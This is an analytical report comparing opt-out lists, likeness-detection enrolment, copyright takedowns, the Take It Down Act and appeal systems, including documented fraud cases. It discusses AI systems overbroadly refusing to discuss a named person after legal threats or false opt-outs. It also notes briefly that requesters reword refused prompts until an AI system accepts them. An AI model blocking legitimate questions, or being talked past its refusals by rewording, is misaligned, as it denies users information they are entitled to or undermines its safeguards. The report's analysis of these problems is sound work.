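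An opt-out list helps only the people who hear about it and apply. An actor's agent can contact ten AI companies in a morning and check later that they complied. A part-time councillor has to do this herself, probably after someone has made a picture that upset her. If she succeeds, the list may also block the local newspaper's harmless illustration of a council meeting and a resident's cartoon about parking charges. OpenAI's policy did not limit the opt-out to harmful pictures.

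The image form gave public figures the advantage, but OpenAI handles requests about ChatGPT's written answers differently. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated personal information out of answers. The company weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. Information about someone's public or professional role is more likely to stay, so a private person will often have a stronger case than a minister.

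Deciding each case separately preserves more legitimate information than blocking a name, but it requires more from the person who complains. She must send proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the specific chats, yet most people have no way of knowing what ChatGPT tells strangers about them. OpenAI also says it can't independently investigate disputed facts. This is a serious difficulty for someone who says the chatbot's story about her is false but has no court judgment or newspaper correction to prove it.

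### Enrolment with a reference image

YouTube's likeness detection comes closest to a Content ID for faces. It began with a small group of creators, and by early 2026 about four million members of YouTube's Partner Program were eligible, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*. YouTube would not disclose who was in its March pilot for officials, candidates and journalists, even when Axios asked specifically about President Trump (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026).

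In April, YouTube extended likeness detection to celebrities, including those without a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). Since May, any adult who owns or manages a channel has been able to enrol in countries where the tool is available. A YouTube spokesperson, quoted in Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*, promised new and established creators "the same level of protection".

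The tool has also expanded beyond faces. YouTube added voice matching in September, mainly to make its matches more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). On 4 December, Diab announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that YouTube had started offering participating artists a search for AI imitations of their singing.

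Many people are eligible for YouTube's likeness detection tool, but it still leaves gaps. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, explains that YouTube scans each new upload once and does not scan older videos. Somebody who enrols because a fake has upset her must report that fake herself, since the tool only looks for later ones. People under 18 cannot enrol, although a schoolchild may have more to fear from a fake video than a film star does.

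YouTube acknowledges that the tool misses some AI-generated videos and also shows people genuine footage of themselves, such as clips that other channels have copied from their videos. It asks users to report both problems but gives no rate for either. Genuine footage does little harm in a review queue, but since August a likeness complaint can lead to a claim that blocks a video completely. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that uploaders can object that the person does not appear in the video or that the footage is not AI-generated, but YouTube has not disclosed how often such disputes succeed.

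YouTube may leave up a video that the tool matched correctly. According to Digital Watch, when someone asks YouTube to remove a video, it considers whether the video looks realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether the person can be uniquely identified. The number of removals would therefore be a poor measure of the tool's accuracy.

Other companies protect different people. On 20 November, ahead of several European elections, TikTok launched its own detection tool for public figures worldwide (CP24, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). It serves politicians and government officials, who prove their identity through an outside company (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). If the aim is to prevent election hoaxes, this is a sensible place to start, but it does nothing for a teacher whose pupils have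 made a fake video of him.

### Four people under each arrangement

The table applies the three methods to four people. The enrolment column assumes that an AI developer adopts rules like YouTube's.

| Person | Rule for everyone | Opt-out list | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Blocks harmful uses and leaves room for news and satire | Strong protection once an agent applies, but harmless pictures disappear too | Staff can enrol her and review the matches |
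| Local official | Covered, though the system may not know whether an accusation is true | Depends on her knowing about the list, and may block local criticism | Eligible, but must find time to enrol and check matches |
| Private person | Covered, even if the system cannot identify him | May not qualify, and seldom applies before harm occurs | Eligible if he is an adult, but unlikely to enrol in advance |
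| Someone who has died | Unclear if the rule depends on consent | Depends on an estate or relative who applies | Cannot record a selfie video |

Only the general rule protects a private person who has taken no action, so it is the best starting point for intimate images and realistic deception, where the harm does not depend on fame. A list can add protection for people who attract unusual amounts of abuse, but it is a poor substitute for the rule because the developer will hear first from people with agents and lawyers.

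Rules based on consent are hard to apply to the dead. After the dispute over videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI let estates and authorised representatives ask for a person's likeness to be kept out of Sora cameos, the feature for putting real people into videos. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear who would count as a public or historical figure, and whether families would have to ask case by case. King has an estate that can negotiate with OpenAI, but a murdered teenager's parents may not know the company accepts such requests, and an eighteenth-century figure may have nobody with a good claim to speak for him.

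On YouTube, relatives can complain about an individual video. People must normally complain for themselves, but Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You* lists the dead, children and vulnerable adults among the exceptions. The relatives have to find the video first, however. They may also disagree with each other or object to an accurate documentary, so a family's wishes cannot settle every case.

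### The cost of enrolling

A person gives up more privacy by enrolling in likeness detection than an owner does by registering a song with Content ID, because the song is usually on sale already. YouTube checks the person's identity document and turns her selfie video into a template, a mathematical description that it can compare with faces in other videos. It keeps the video, the template and her legal name for up to three years after she last signs in, so the period restarts each time she signs in.

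She can delete this material by turning the feature off, but details from her identity document also go into a payments profile, which she must delete separately. If she asks YouTube to remove a video, its reviewers may see a picture from her selfie video. YouTube does not use the data to train its generative AI models without her consent.

These safeguards reduce the risk, but she cannot replace her face if the template leaks. Having to give a company their identity document and face will also put off some of the people with the most to gain. A woman hiding from a violent former husband, for example, may badly want to know about fake videos of herself but have good reason not to share either.

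Enrolment affects other people too. To find the faces of enrolled creators, YouTube has to scan all the faces in new uploads, including children's. It discards the results for everyone else immediately and says the tool cannot identify them. But these people have not agreed to the scan, and many will never hear of it.

If every AI developer copied this system, a person who wanted full protection would have to give her facial data to each of them. A shared register would let her submit it once, but a single theft could expose everyone on the register. Its protection would also be incomplete unless the makers of downloadable models agreed to use it, and those models may run on computers that no company controls.

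If a system refuses to depict real people by default, only those willing to be depicted need to enrol, and developers don't have to collect biometric data from people who want protection. OpenAI moved in this direction with Sora 2. In October 2025, Biometric Update reported that the company had promised stronger safeguards against copying the voice or likeness of people who had not opted in. Under this rule, the woman in hiding submits nothing, and an actor who wants to appear in fans' videos gives up some privacy by choice. But the rule also blocks users who have legitimate reasons to depict someone who has not enrolled. For example, a satirist would need permission to depict a prime minister, who would probably refuse.

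## False claims and people who exploit the rules

Opt-out lists, takedown notices and face registers all rely on people telling the company that they own a song, that a picture shows them, or that they never agreed to the picture. Some of these claims are wrong, and the best remedy depends on why they are wrong.

- **Honest error.** A fan asks YouTube to remove a copy of a singer's video without knowing that only the singer or her agent may ask. A clearer form could prevent this.
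- **Carelessness at scale.** A company's software reports millions of web addresses and nobody checks a sample. The company has little reason to improve unless mistakes cost it something, such as a lower limit on how many requests it may send.
- **Deliberate abuse.** A restaurant owner claims copyright in a critic's video to get rid of it. A clearer form does nothing here, because he already knows the claim is false.

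A single notice seldom shows whether a false claim was a mistake or deliberate. A film studio that reports the wrong film once has probably made a mistake, but if a stranger reports forty bad reviews of the same restaurant, the pattern suggests intent.

### How much abuse YouTube finds

In YouTube's first set of figures, reviewers judged 8.6% of requests on its public web form to be likely false claims of ownership, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. In 2025, the share was still above 6% and still over ten times the rate for the other removal tools, according to TorrentFreak.

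YouTube's published breakdown for the second half of 2023 separates abuse from invalid requests, such as a trademark complaint sent on a copyright form.

| Tool | Who can use it | Content removed | Invalid | Judged abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone with an account | 86.30% | 6.48% | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match Tool | About 3.1 million channels | 94.93% | 4.04% | 0.96% |
| Enterprise Webform | Rights holders that YouTube approves | 98.60% | 1.34% | 0.00% |

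Open access probably explains part of the gap, since people can file false claims through the web form without getting approval first. But selection could produce a large gap even if restricting access prevented no abuse. YouTube gives its better tools to people with a record of valid requests, so the honest users who file the most requests leave the web form, while the people YouTube turned down keep using it.

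Suppose the web form receives 300 abusive requests and 4,700 honest ones in a month, an abuse rate of 6%. If large film studios also sent their 95,000 honest requests through the form, the rate would fall to 0.3%, even though the number of abusive requests stayed the same.

Detection rates may differ too, because reviewers are likely to look harder at a stranger's request than at an approved studio's. But the Copyright Match Tool's design may explain part of the gap by preventing some abuse. The tool starts from copies that YouTube's software has found, so it is of little use to someone who wants to remove a critic's original video. The figures alone don't show how much abuse would disappear if YouTube closed the form.

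### The article that disappeared from Google

On 25 March 2026 the trade magazine Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a British company that bought news websites and used their standing in Google's rankings to promote online casinos. By 30 March Google had removed the article from its search results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, traced the removal to a copyright notice that accused the magazine of copying a 2024 article in the technology publication The Verge. The Verge had not complained, and the investigation was original.

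The notice described its sender only as the "US Hub" of an unnamed private entity. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) cautions that the evidence does not establish who sent it. For a few days, the notice kept people who searched for the exact headline from finding the article. Google restored the article by 31 March, after Press Gazette asked the company for comment.

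In June, Google removed another Press Gazette article about Clickout Media from its search results. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that the sender this time used the name DRF Corp and said the magazine had copied a Reddit post about casinos. Both notices accused the magazine of copying "our entire content word for word", which suggests a common template but not necessarily a common author. Google restored the second article on 2 July.

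Google did not tell Press Gazette about either removal. The magazine learned of them from search specialists who were following the story (Waugh, 2026, *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*). The same sender had filed more than 10,000 requests. A local blog without expert readers might not notice such a removal for months.

### The T-shirt sellers

False notices can also take customers from a competitor. In November 2023 Google sued two men, believed to live in Vietnam, who appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. Google (2023) alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web pages, particularly those of rival T-shirt shops. It suspected them of targeting over half a million more.

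The men claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, among others. The notice in Musk's name concerned a shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes typed "this is funny game" in the box for the company's name. A person reading these notices would have been suspicious, but Google received requests to remove more than 600 million web addresses a year and often had to rely on the sender's word.

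In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), Google sued the defendants over false copyright notices. Google had removed many of the pages named in the notices before it or their owners discovered the fraud. It said one large retailer lost more than $5 million in sales around the 2022 holiday season, and that Google lost $2 million to $3 million in advertising from that retailer alone. The defendants never responded to these figures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Google by default and banned them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts.

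Google asked for no money. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, the order is unlikely to have much effect on other scammers. It may not be easy to enforce against the two defendants either, since they had 65 accounts and closing one would have left the other 64 open.

### Royalties from 50,000 songs

The most lucrative of these frauds took place in Content ID, the tool with the strictest admission rules. Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company called MediaMuv and claimed more than 50,000 songs they did not own. *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023) reports that they received about $23.4 million.

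MediaMuv used Content ID through a trusted member company and was not a member itself, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. YouTube had checked that company, but this gave little protection once the company accepted the fraudsters. In some cases the fraudsters forged documents from the artists, as TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021) describes.

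The scheme ran from 2017 until at least April 2021. The average song brought in about $470, or little more than $100 a year, a loss a musician could easily overlook. Tax investigators built the criminal case, and both men pleaded guilty. Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46. The court also ordered them to pay $3.3 million in restitution (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*), about 14% of what they took.

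### Notices that hide unflattering facts

Some false claimants want to suppress news about a particular person. Shreya Tewari, a researcher at the notice archive Lumen, found nearly 34,000 takedown notices that appeared to rely on backdated copies of articles. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) describes the method:

1. The sender copies a genuine news article to another website and gives the copy an earlier date.
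2. The sender tells a search engine or web host that the genuine article infringes the copyright in the copy.
3. The sender deletes the copy, so that the text does not stay online in any form.

Only 30 senders filed these notices, an average of more than 1,100 each, against 550 domains. Most targets were news sites, and the articles generally reported allegations of corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct against the same set of people. Tewari searched for only one technique, so her count does not show what share of all notices are false. A Techdirt reader suggested looking up both pages in the Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of websites. That would expose some fakes, but only if the archive had saved the pages at the right time.

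Other people forge a judge's signature. Law professor Eugene Volokh used Lumen to examine court orders that people submitted to Google over four years. According to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*, nearly 200 of the 700 orders were highly suspect, and Volokh confirmed 80 as forgeries. One company built its whole business on fake orders, and the Texas attorney general later prosecuted it.

### Why penalties rarely deter

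Under Section 512(f) of US copyright law, a person who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes is liable for the resulting damage. The word "knowingly" protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also protects many people who are careless.

The leading case began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a short home video of her young son dancing to a Prince song. Universal Music sent YouTube a takedown notice, and Lenz sued. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But an owner that does so and sincerely believes the use is not fair is not liable, even if that belief is wrong and unreasonable.

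The court allowed Lenz to argue that Universal had actual knowledge of the misrepresentation. It did not let her argue wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth) because she had not shown that Universal believed the video was probably fair use. The U.S. Department of Justice agreed in its brief to the Supreme Court, *Lenz v. Universal* (2017), that liability requires actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, ten years after Lenz posted her video.

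Goldman (2026) writes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that courts have applied the knowledge requirement strictly for over twenty years, although more of them now accept wilful blindness as sufficient. The games company Bungie won one of the rare successful cases, in which the defendant made an unusual admission. According to *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, he admitted that he had knowingly sent notices without authority and had "gravely messed up".

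Someone who impersonates Taylor Swift knows the claim is false, so the knowledge requirement is not the main obstacle to suing a fraudster. The victim first has to find the sender, who may be in another country and have used an invented name. Courtney Radsch, who studies the use of copyright law against journalists, told Waugh that as far as she could tell, nobody had used the criminal penalties against people who target reporters.

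A sender who cares only about money is deterred if

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the probability of having to pay, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the false notice. If hiding an article is worth $500 and one sender in 10,000 ever pays, the penalty must exceed $5 million. If one in 100 pays, $50,000 is enough. Finding more of the senders can therefore do as much as a hundredfold increase in the penalty. Sending a notice costs very little, and Waugh found freelancers offering to do it for as little as €20.

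### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which the United States adopted in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without consent, whether the images are authentic or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images when notified. The criminal ban took effect immediately and the platforms' duties a year later, on 19 May 2026, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

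A platform must now remove an image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency (FTC (2026)). The duty covers websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for users' own content. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, one company's request form, lists four requirements:

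1. A physical or electronic signature from the person shown or an authorised representative.
2. Enough information to find the image, such as its web address.
3. A brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent to its publication.
4. Contact details.

The Act resembles the copyright procedure but has fewer safeguards for the uploader.

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
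| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Uploader's formal reply | Counter-notice | None in the Act |
| Liability for a false request | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | None in the Act |
| Risk to a platform that ignores a valid request | Loss of its safe harbour | Civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation |

EFF and other critics fear that people will use the Act to remove lawful material, as they have used copyright notices. Platforms have more to lose by leaving an image up than by removing it, as they do under copyright law. Small websites may also be unable to investigate a report within two days, so they may remove everything reported.

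Supporters answer that delay does more harm here than in copyright. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that AI makes anyone a potential target and that the law gives victims of exploitation and extortion some recourse. In a paper listed by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Eric Gilbert and coauthors argue that copyright law works badly for these victims and that new laws should speed up removal.

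For pictures that really are intimate, the 1% threshold supports fast removal, because the platform should remove an image even if nine out of ten such requests are false. The threshold does not justify removing a video of a politician's speech because someone has falsely called it intimate. A reviewer can reject that request in seconds, but an automatic system that acts on every completed form will remove the video.

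However, a reviewer cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. Somebody with a grudge could report an adult performer's own lawful pictures while claiming to be her representative. The Act gives her no formal way to reply, so she would depend on whatever appeal the platform chose to offer.

The FTC opened a complaints website when enforcement began and had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by the next day (Newsroom America). The template letter stresses that it is not a formal finding of a violation, but tells the recipient to comply immediately (FTC). In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells people to complain if a platform has not acted after 48 hours.

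The same website accepts complaints about platforms that offer no removal process, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Both kinds of complaint can show where platforms remove too little, but not how many requests are false, and the Act does not require platforms to publish that number. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a tracking number, and a platform that does this could count false requests fairly easily.

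### How someone could misuse an AI opt-out

The Act probably does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes privately for one user. But a developer that accepts opt-outs or responds to legal complaints also has to decide whom to believe.

Suppose newspapers have proved that Joan Pritchard, the invented finance minister, hid a loan from parliament. At least three people could try to stop an AI system from discussing her:

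- Pritchard uses her own name to ask the developer to block all content about her.
- Her lawyer says the reports are false and threatens to sue unless the system stops mentioning the loan.
- A political rival poses as Pritchard and opts her out, so that voters cannot ask the system about her budget.

Pritchard can hide true facts without making a false statement in her request, because the opt-out covers everything about a person. A copyright claimant who wants to hide a true article, by contrast, usually has to lie about owning it. Rules that punish false statements would therefore not affect Pritchard.

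The evidence for these dangers comes mainly from search engines. Researchers have documented false notices and forged court orders that concealed unflattering articles, and Google has documented senders who posed as celebrities. The nearest AI example is ChatGPT's block on the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI. Hood had a legitimate complaint, and OpenAI has not explained the block. The episode suggests that a legal threat can lead to an overly broad block, but it is not evidence that Hood misused his threat.

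People may be using AI opt-outs to hide true facts, or impersonating the subjects of content to obtain opt-outs, but this is conjecture. The copyright record makes both plausible because the motives are the same and requests take little effort.

A false opt-out could also do more damage than a false takedown notice. A notice against one article leaves other articles about the loan in place, but blocking Pritchard's name affects every later question about her. A false opt-out would be harder to discover, too. Press Gazette could search for its own headline and see that the article was missing, but a user whose question about Pritchard is refused may assume that the system is being cautious.

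Unlike a platform that receives a copyright notice, the developer has no duty under Section 512 to act quickly on an opt-out, so it can take a week to check a doubtful request that involves no urgent danger.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table applies six remedies to the three attempts to block discussion of Pritchard.

| Remedy | Pritchard's own opt-out | Her lawyer's false threat | The rival's impersonation |
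|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | No effect | Little effect | Stops most attempts |
| Narrow scope | Leaves the loan open to discussion | Gives the developer a rule to cite | Limits the damage |
| Expiry | Ends the block unless she renews it | Prompts another review | Ends the block unless the rival returns |
| Public log | Reporters may notice the request | Outsiders can test the claim | Pritchard may discover it |
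| Penalty | None if she told no lie | Possible if she knew the claim was false | Possible if someone finds the rival |
| Loss of access | Hard to justify | Cannot stop a lawyer's letter | Weak if new accounts are free |

Identity checks would have made the T-shirt scheme much harder, because its organisers used dozens of accounts and false names. The checks would have helped less against MediaMuv, whose owners lied about their rights to the songs. They also require genuine victims to give up some privacy.

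Limiting what an opt-out covers is the best protection against powerful people who use the list under their own names. The developer could let Pritchard opt out of realistic pictures of herself but not out of written answers about her official conduct, so opting out would not help her hide the loan. Private people could still ask the developer to suppress their addresses or medical histories, in which the public usually has little interest.

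Making opt-outs expire limits the number of undetected false ones in force. If ten false opt-outs arrive each month and none is detected, the developer has 600 in force after five years. If each lapses after twelve months and nobody renews it, the number levels off at 120. But genuine victims of harassment must also renew, possibly just when they have managed to stop thinking about the harassment. A reminder with one-click renewal would reduce that burden, though impostors could use it too.

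Much of the evidence in this section comes from public logs. Press Gazette found the text of the first notice in Lumen's archive, and Tewari and Volokh used the archive to find patterns across many senders. Radsch points out that Google publishes its copyright notices this way but Meta does not.

A public list of everyone who had opted out of an AI system would draw attention to them, which would defeat the purpose of opting out. Lumen, which faces a similar problem, removes the names of people who say they were defamed and shows some sensitive web addresses only to affiliated researchers. It generally leaves in the names of law firms and other companies. An AI developer could likewise publish totals and the names of professional agents, and let independent researchers inspect the rest under strict conditions.

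The threat of losing access deters abuse best when the access is valuable and hard to regain. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, but a free account is easy to replace. A talent agency that files opt-outs for 2,000 clients has more to lose from a ban. The developer can check such an agency by reviewing a small random sample of its requests. If 10% of the requests are unauthorised or name the wrong person, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The developer could then limit the agency to a few requests a week until its accuracy improves, and ban only agencies that lie.

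Requesters also exploit the rules, for example by rewording a refused request until the system accepts it. Checks on claimants don't prevent this.

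## What a working appeal requires

Checks on claimants stop some false claims, and an appeal is supposed to correct the mistakes that remain. It can do that only if people know about it, dare to use it and get an answer while it still matters. YouTube publishes enough data about its disputes to show where people drop out of the process.

### The stages of a Content ID dispute

Under the rules in YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant decides the first two rounds.

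| Round | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers | What the uploader risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | The claim lapses | A copyright strike, if the claimant requests removal |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | The claim lapses | The same, but removal is now the claimant's only way to refuse |
| Counter-notice | YouTube checks the form, then the claimant sues or yields | 10 business days | The video returns | A lawsuit, and a name and address in the claimant's hands |

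A claimant that uses all its time can make these rounds last about seven weeks, not counting the time the uploader and YouTube take between rounds. If the claim blocks the video, the uploader may skip the first round, which cuts the wait to about three weeks. If the claimant sues, the video stays down until the case ends, according to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*.

If the claimant doesn't respond in any round, the uploader wins, which is a sensible default because the claimant made the accusation. But the uploader's risk grows with each round. After a failed appeal, the claimant can schedule the removal for a week later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal or deleting the video.

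YouTube's figures for claims made in the second half of 2023 show how few people go through all the rounds.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that the uploader lost | 1,405,147 |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the first round | 179,008 |
| Appeals that the uploader lost | 81,833 |
| Lost appeals that ended in removal | 13,486 |
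| Counter-notices after those removals | 2,996 |

About 94% of the uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal. Some of them had no case, but if only one in ten would have won, they gave up about 132,000 winnable cases, more than the 97,175 appeals that uploaders won in that period. Of the appeals that uploaders lost, 84% ended with the uploader withdrawing the appeal or deleting the video. These uploaders may have realised they were wrong or feared a copyright strike.

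Uploaders who appealed a rejected dispute won 75% of the time in 2025, according to TorrentFreak, compared with 54% for all appeals in the earlier period. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that claimants had wrongly rejected three-quarters of disputes. Some claimants also evidently drop their claims rather than file the removal request that rejecting an appeal requires.

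In 2025, 10,698 claims, or about one in 234,000, reached the stage where the claimant must sue or drop the claim. Fewer than 1% of those, or at most about a hundred, led to a lawsuit. Dropping a claim at this stage isn't evidence that it was false, since few companies would pay lawyers to fight over something as minor as a holiday video.

The other uploaders did not necessarily get their videos back. In the 2023 figures, the equivalent count covers every counter-notice submitted, and YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of counter-notices of all kinds to the claimant. It rejected most of the rest because they lacked a legally required detail, such as an address, or did not explain why the uploader had a right to the material. Saying that you credited the copyright owner is not enough. If the 2025 figure works the same way, many of the 10,698 uploaders lost before their counter-notices reached the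 claimant.

### The claimant as judge

A record label has a financial interest in rejecting a dispute because it may then keep the advertising income from the video. YouTube says it cannot decide disputes itself because it doesn't know who licensed what to whom and can't determine whether a use is fair.

That is a good reply for the two rappers who licensed the same beat, because the answer is in contracts that YouTube has never seen. It is less convincing when the mistake is visible in the reference file. YouTube already has a team that looks for reference files containing birdsong, stock sound effects or public-domain recordings. If the partner ignores a query about a file, YouTube removes it and releases every claim based on it. YouTube could apply the same judgement to disputes that point out such files, and leave arguments about contracts to the parties.

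The appeal round offsets some of the claimant's bias by giving the claimant more to lose from saying no. But it can only help people who get that far, and EFF argues that many creators don't dare to. EFF describes the process as confusing and says creators feel pressure from YouTube not to dispute claims, for fear of losing their channels.

*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) reports similar fears in 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement. The creators described long appeals, opaque messages from YouTube and worries about privacy. When an appeal failed, some asked their viewers and fellow creators to spread the complaint on social media. The sample includes only creators who chose to complain publicly, so it can't show how common these experiences are. It does show that publicity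 serves as an unofficial appeal, which works best for people who already have an audience.

### An experiment with an independent judge

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested whether an outside body would make appeals work better. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and paired "providers", who stood in for platforms, with "creators".

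In each round the provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" meant taking the creator's content down and "no" meant leaving it up. The creator had 30 seconds with the same maze, because people usually know their own work better than a platform does. Half the mazes had a solution. The payments copied the incentives of copyright law:

- Each player began a round with 10 tokens, and a takedown cost the creator 4.
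- A wrong takedown cost the provider nothing. Each time the provider wrongly left something up, it added ten percentage points to the risk of losing everything it had earned over five rounds.
- The creator could pay 2 tokens for a counter-notice, which had a one-in-four chance of reaching the provider. The provider could then change its mind or ignore it.

About half the students played only this game. The others could also appeal a failed counter-notice to an independent body for a fee of 5 tokens. If the creator won, the body reversed the takedown and the creator received 8 tokens from the provider.

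| Result in the last 15 rounds | Without the body | With the body |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| First decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Final outcomes that were right | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Without the appeals body, creators contested fewer takedowns as the game went on, because they learned that objecting was useless. The body gave them a reason to object. Providers' first decisions improved less, and that improvement could have been due to chance. Wrong takedowns fell from 30% of all decisions to 19%, but wrong decisions to leave content up rose from 12% to 18%. Providers became clearly more accurate only on the easy mazes. Most of the gain in final outcomes came from the appeals body, which heard 90 complaints and upheld 58.

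In the experiment, the appeals body never makes a mistake. If it had decided one complaint in five wrongly and the players had behaved the same way, about 72% of final outcomes would have been right instead of 75%, which is still a large improvement. A harder problem is that every maze either has a solution or doesn't, whereas two good lawyers can disagree about a parody. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when people will appeal than about how accurate a real appeals body would be.

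### Europe's copyright rules

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive made large sharing platforms directly liable for what their users upload. To avoid liability, a platform must, among other things, try to block works that rights holders have told it about, which in practice requires a filter. Poland asked the EU's highest court to annul the rule as a threat to free expression.

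The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) upheld the rule but interpreted it narrowly. The court held that a filter that may not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. Nobody may require a platform to block material that it could find unlawful only through its own independent assessment. The court listed complaint procedures as a further safeguard, for lawful uploads that the filter blocks anyway. A platform therefore can't justify a crude filter by letting users appeal.

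Germany wrote a similar idea into law in 2021. Waiblinger and Pukas (2022), in *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law*, explain that a platform must initially leave up any use that is "presumably permitted". To qualify, an upload must meet three conditions:

1. It uses less than half of the other person's work, though it may use a whole picture.
2. It combines that material with something else.
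3. The use is minor, or the uploader has flagged it as legally permitted. Minor means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of a picture, and little or no commercial gain.

A rights holder who disagrees has to complain, and the platform must settle the complaint within a week. The upload stays up in the meantime and counts as lawful for that period even if the rights holder wins. Elaine's three-second clip from a TED Talk would be well within the 15-second limit. The law school's video might need a flag, because lawyers comparing songs can quickly exceed it.

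The law has exceptions for material that loses its value quickly. It has special provisions for the first release of a film, and a "red button" lets trusted rights holders take down a presumably permitted use immediately. The law doesn't define who is trusted. Waiblinger and Pukas also report serious doubts about whether EU law allows an infringing upload to be treated as lawful during the complaint.

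### How often outside reviewers disagree with platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a broader right to appeal. They can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to a certified independent body, usually for free, while the platform pays the costs. This resembles the arrangement in Fiala and Husovec's experiment, except that the body's decisions are not binding.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to Stieffatre.

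More recent figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. The centre is one of the certified bodies, and in the cases where it could examine the content it overturned:

- 52% of decisions to remove something
- 63% of decisions to leave something up
- 35% of account suspensions, though it reviewed fewer than 150 of these

These rates cover only decisions that people chose to contest, so they are not error rates for all moderation. The centre examined the content in 28% of its 10,285 decisions. In the other 72%, the platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default. Counting those defaults raises the centre's overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%.

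*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a German dispute settlement body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its cases. The article acknowledges that missing information decided many of them. Where User Rights made a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1%. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that such bodies are needed.

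Winning an appeal often doesn't change what the platform does with the content. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe knew of just a "handful of cases" in which a platform had removed harmful content after losing, according to RTÉ. The centre also took 65 days on average to reach a decision, so a ruling on a campaign video may come after the election.

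These bodies don't fill the gaps in the systems this report compares. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about copyright or impersonation, and the six services it covers are all social media platforms.

### An appeal with nothing to restore

When YouTube reverses a takedown, it restores the video. If an AI system refuses a prompt before making a picture, no picture exists to restore, so the developer has to let the request run again. Another layer of the system may then refuse the result, so a successful appeal has to apply to every layer.

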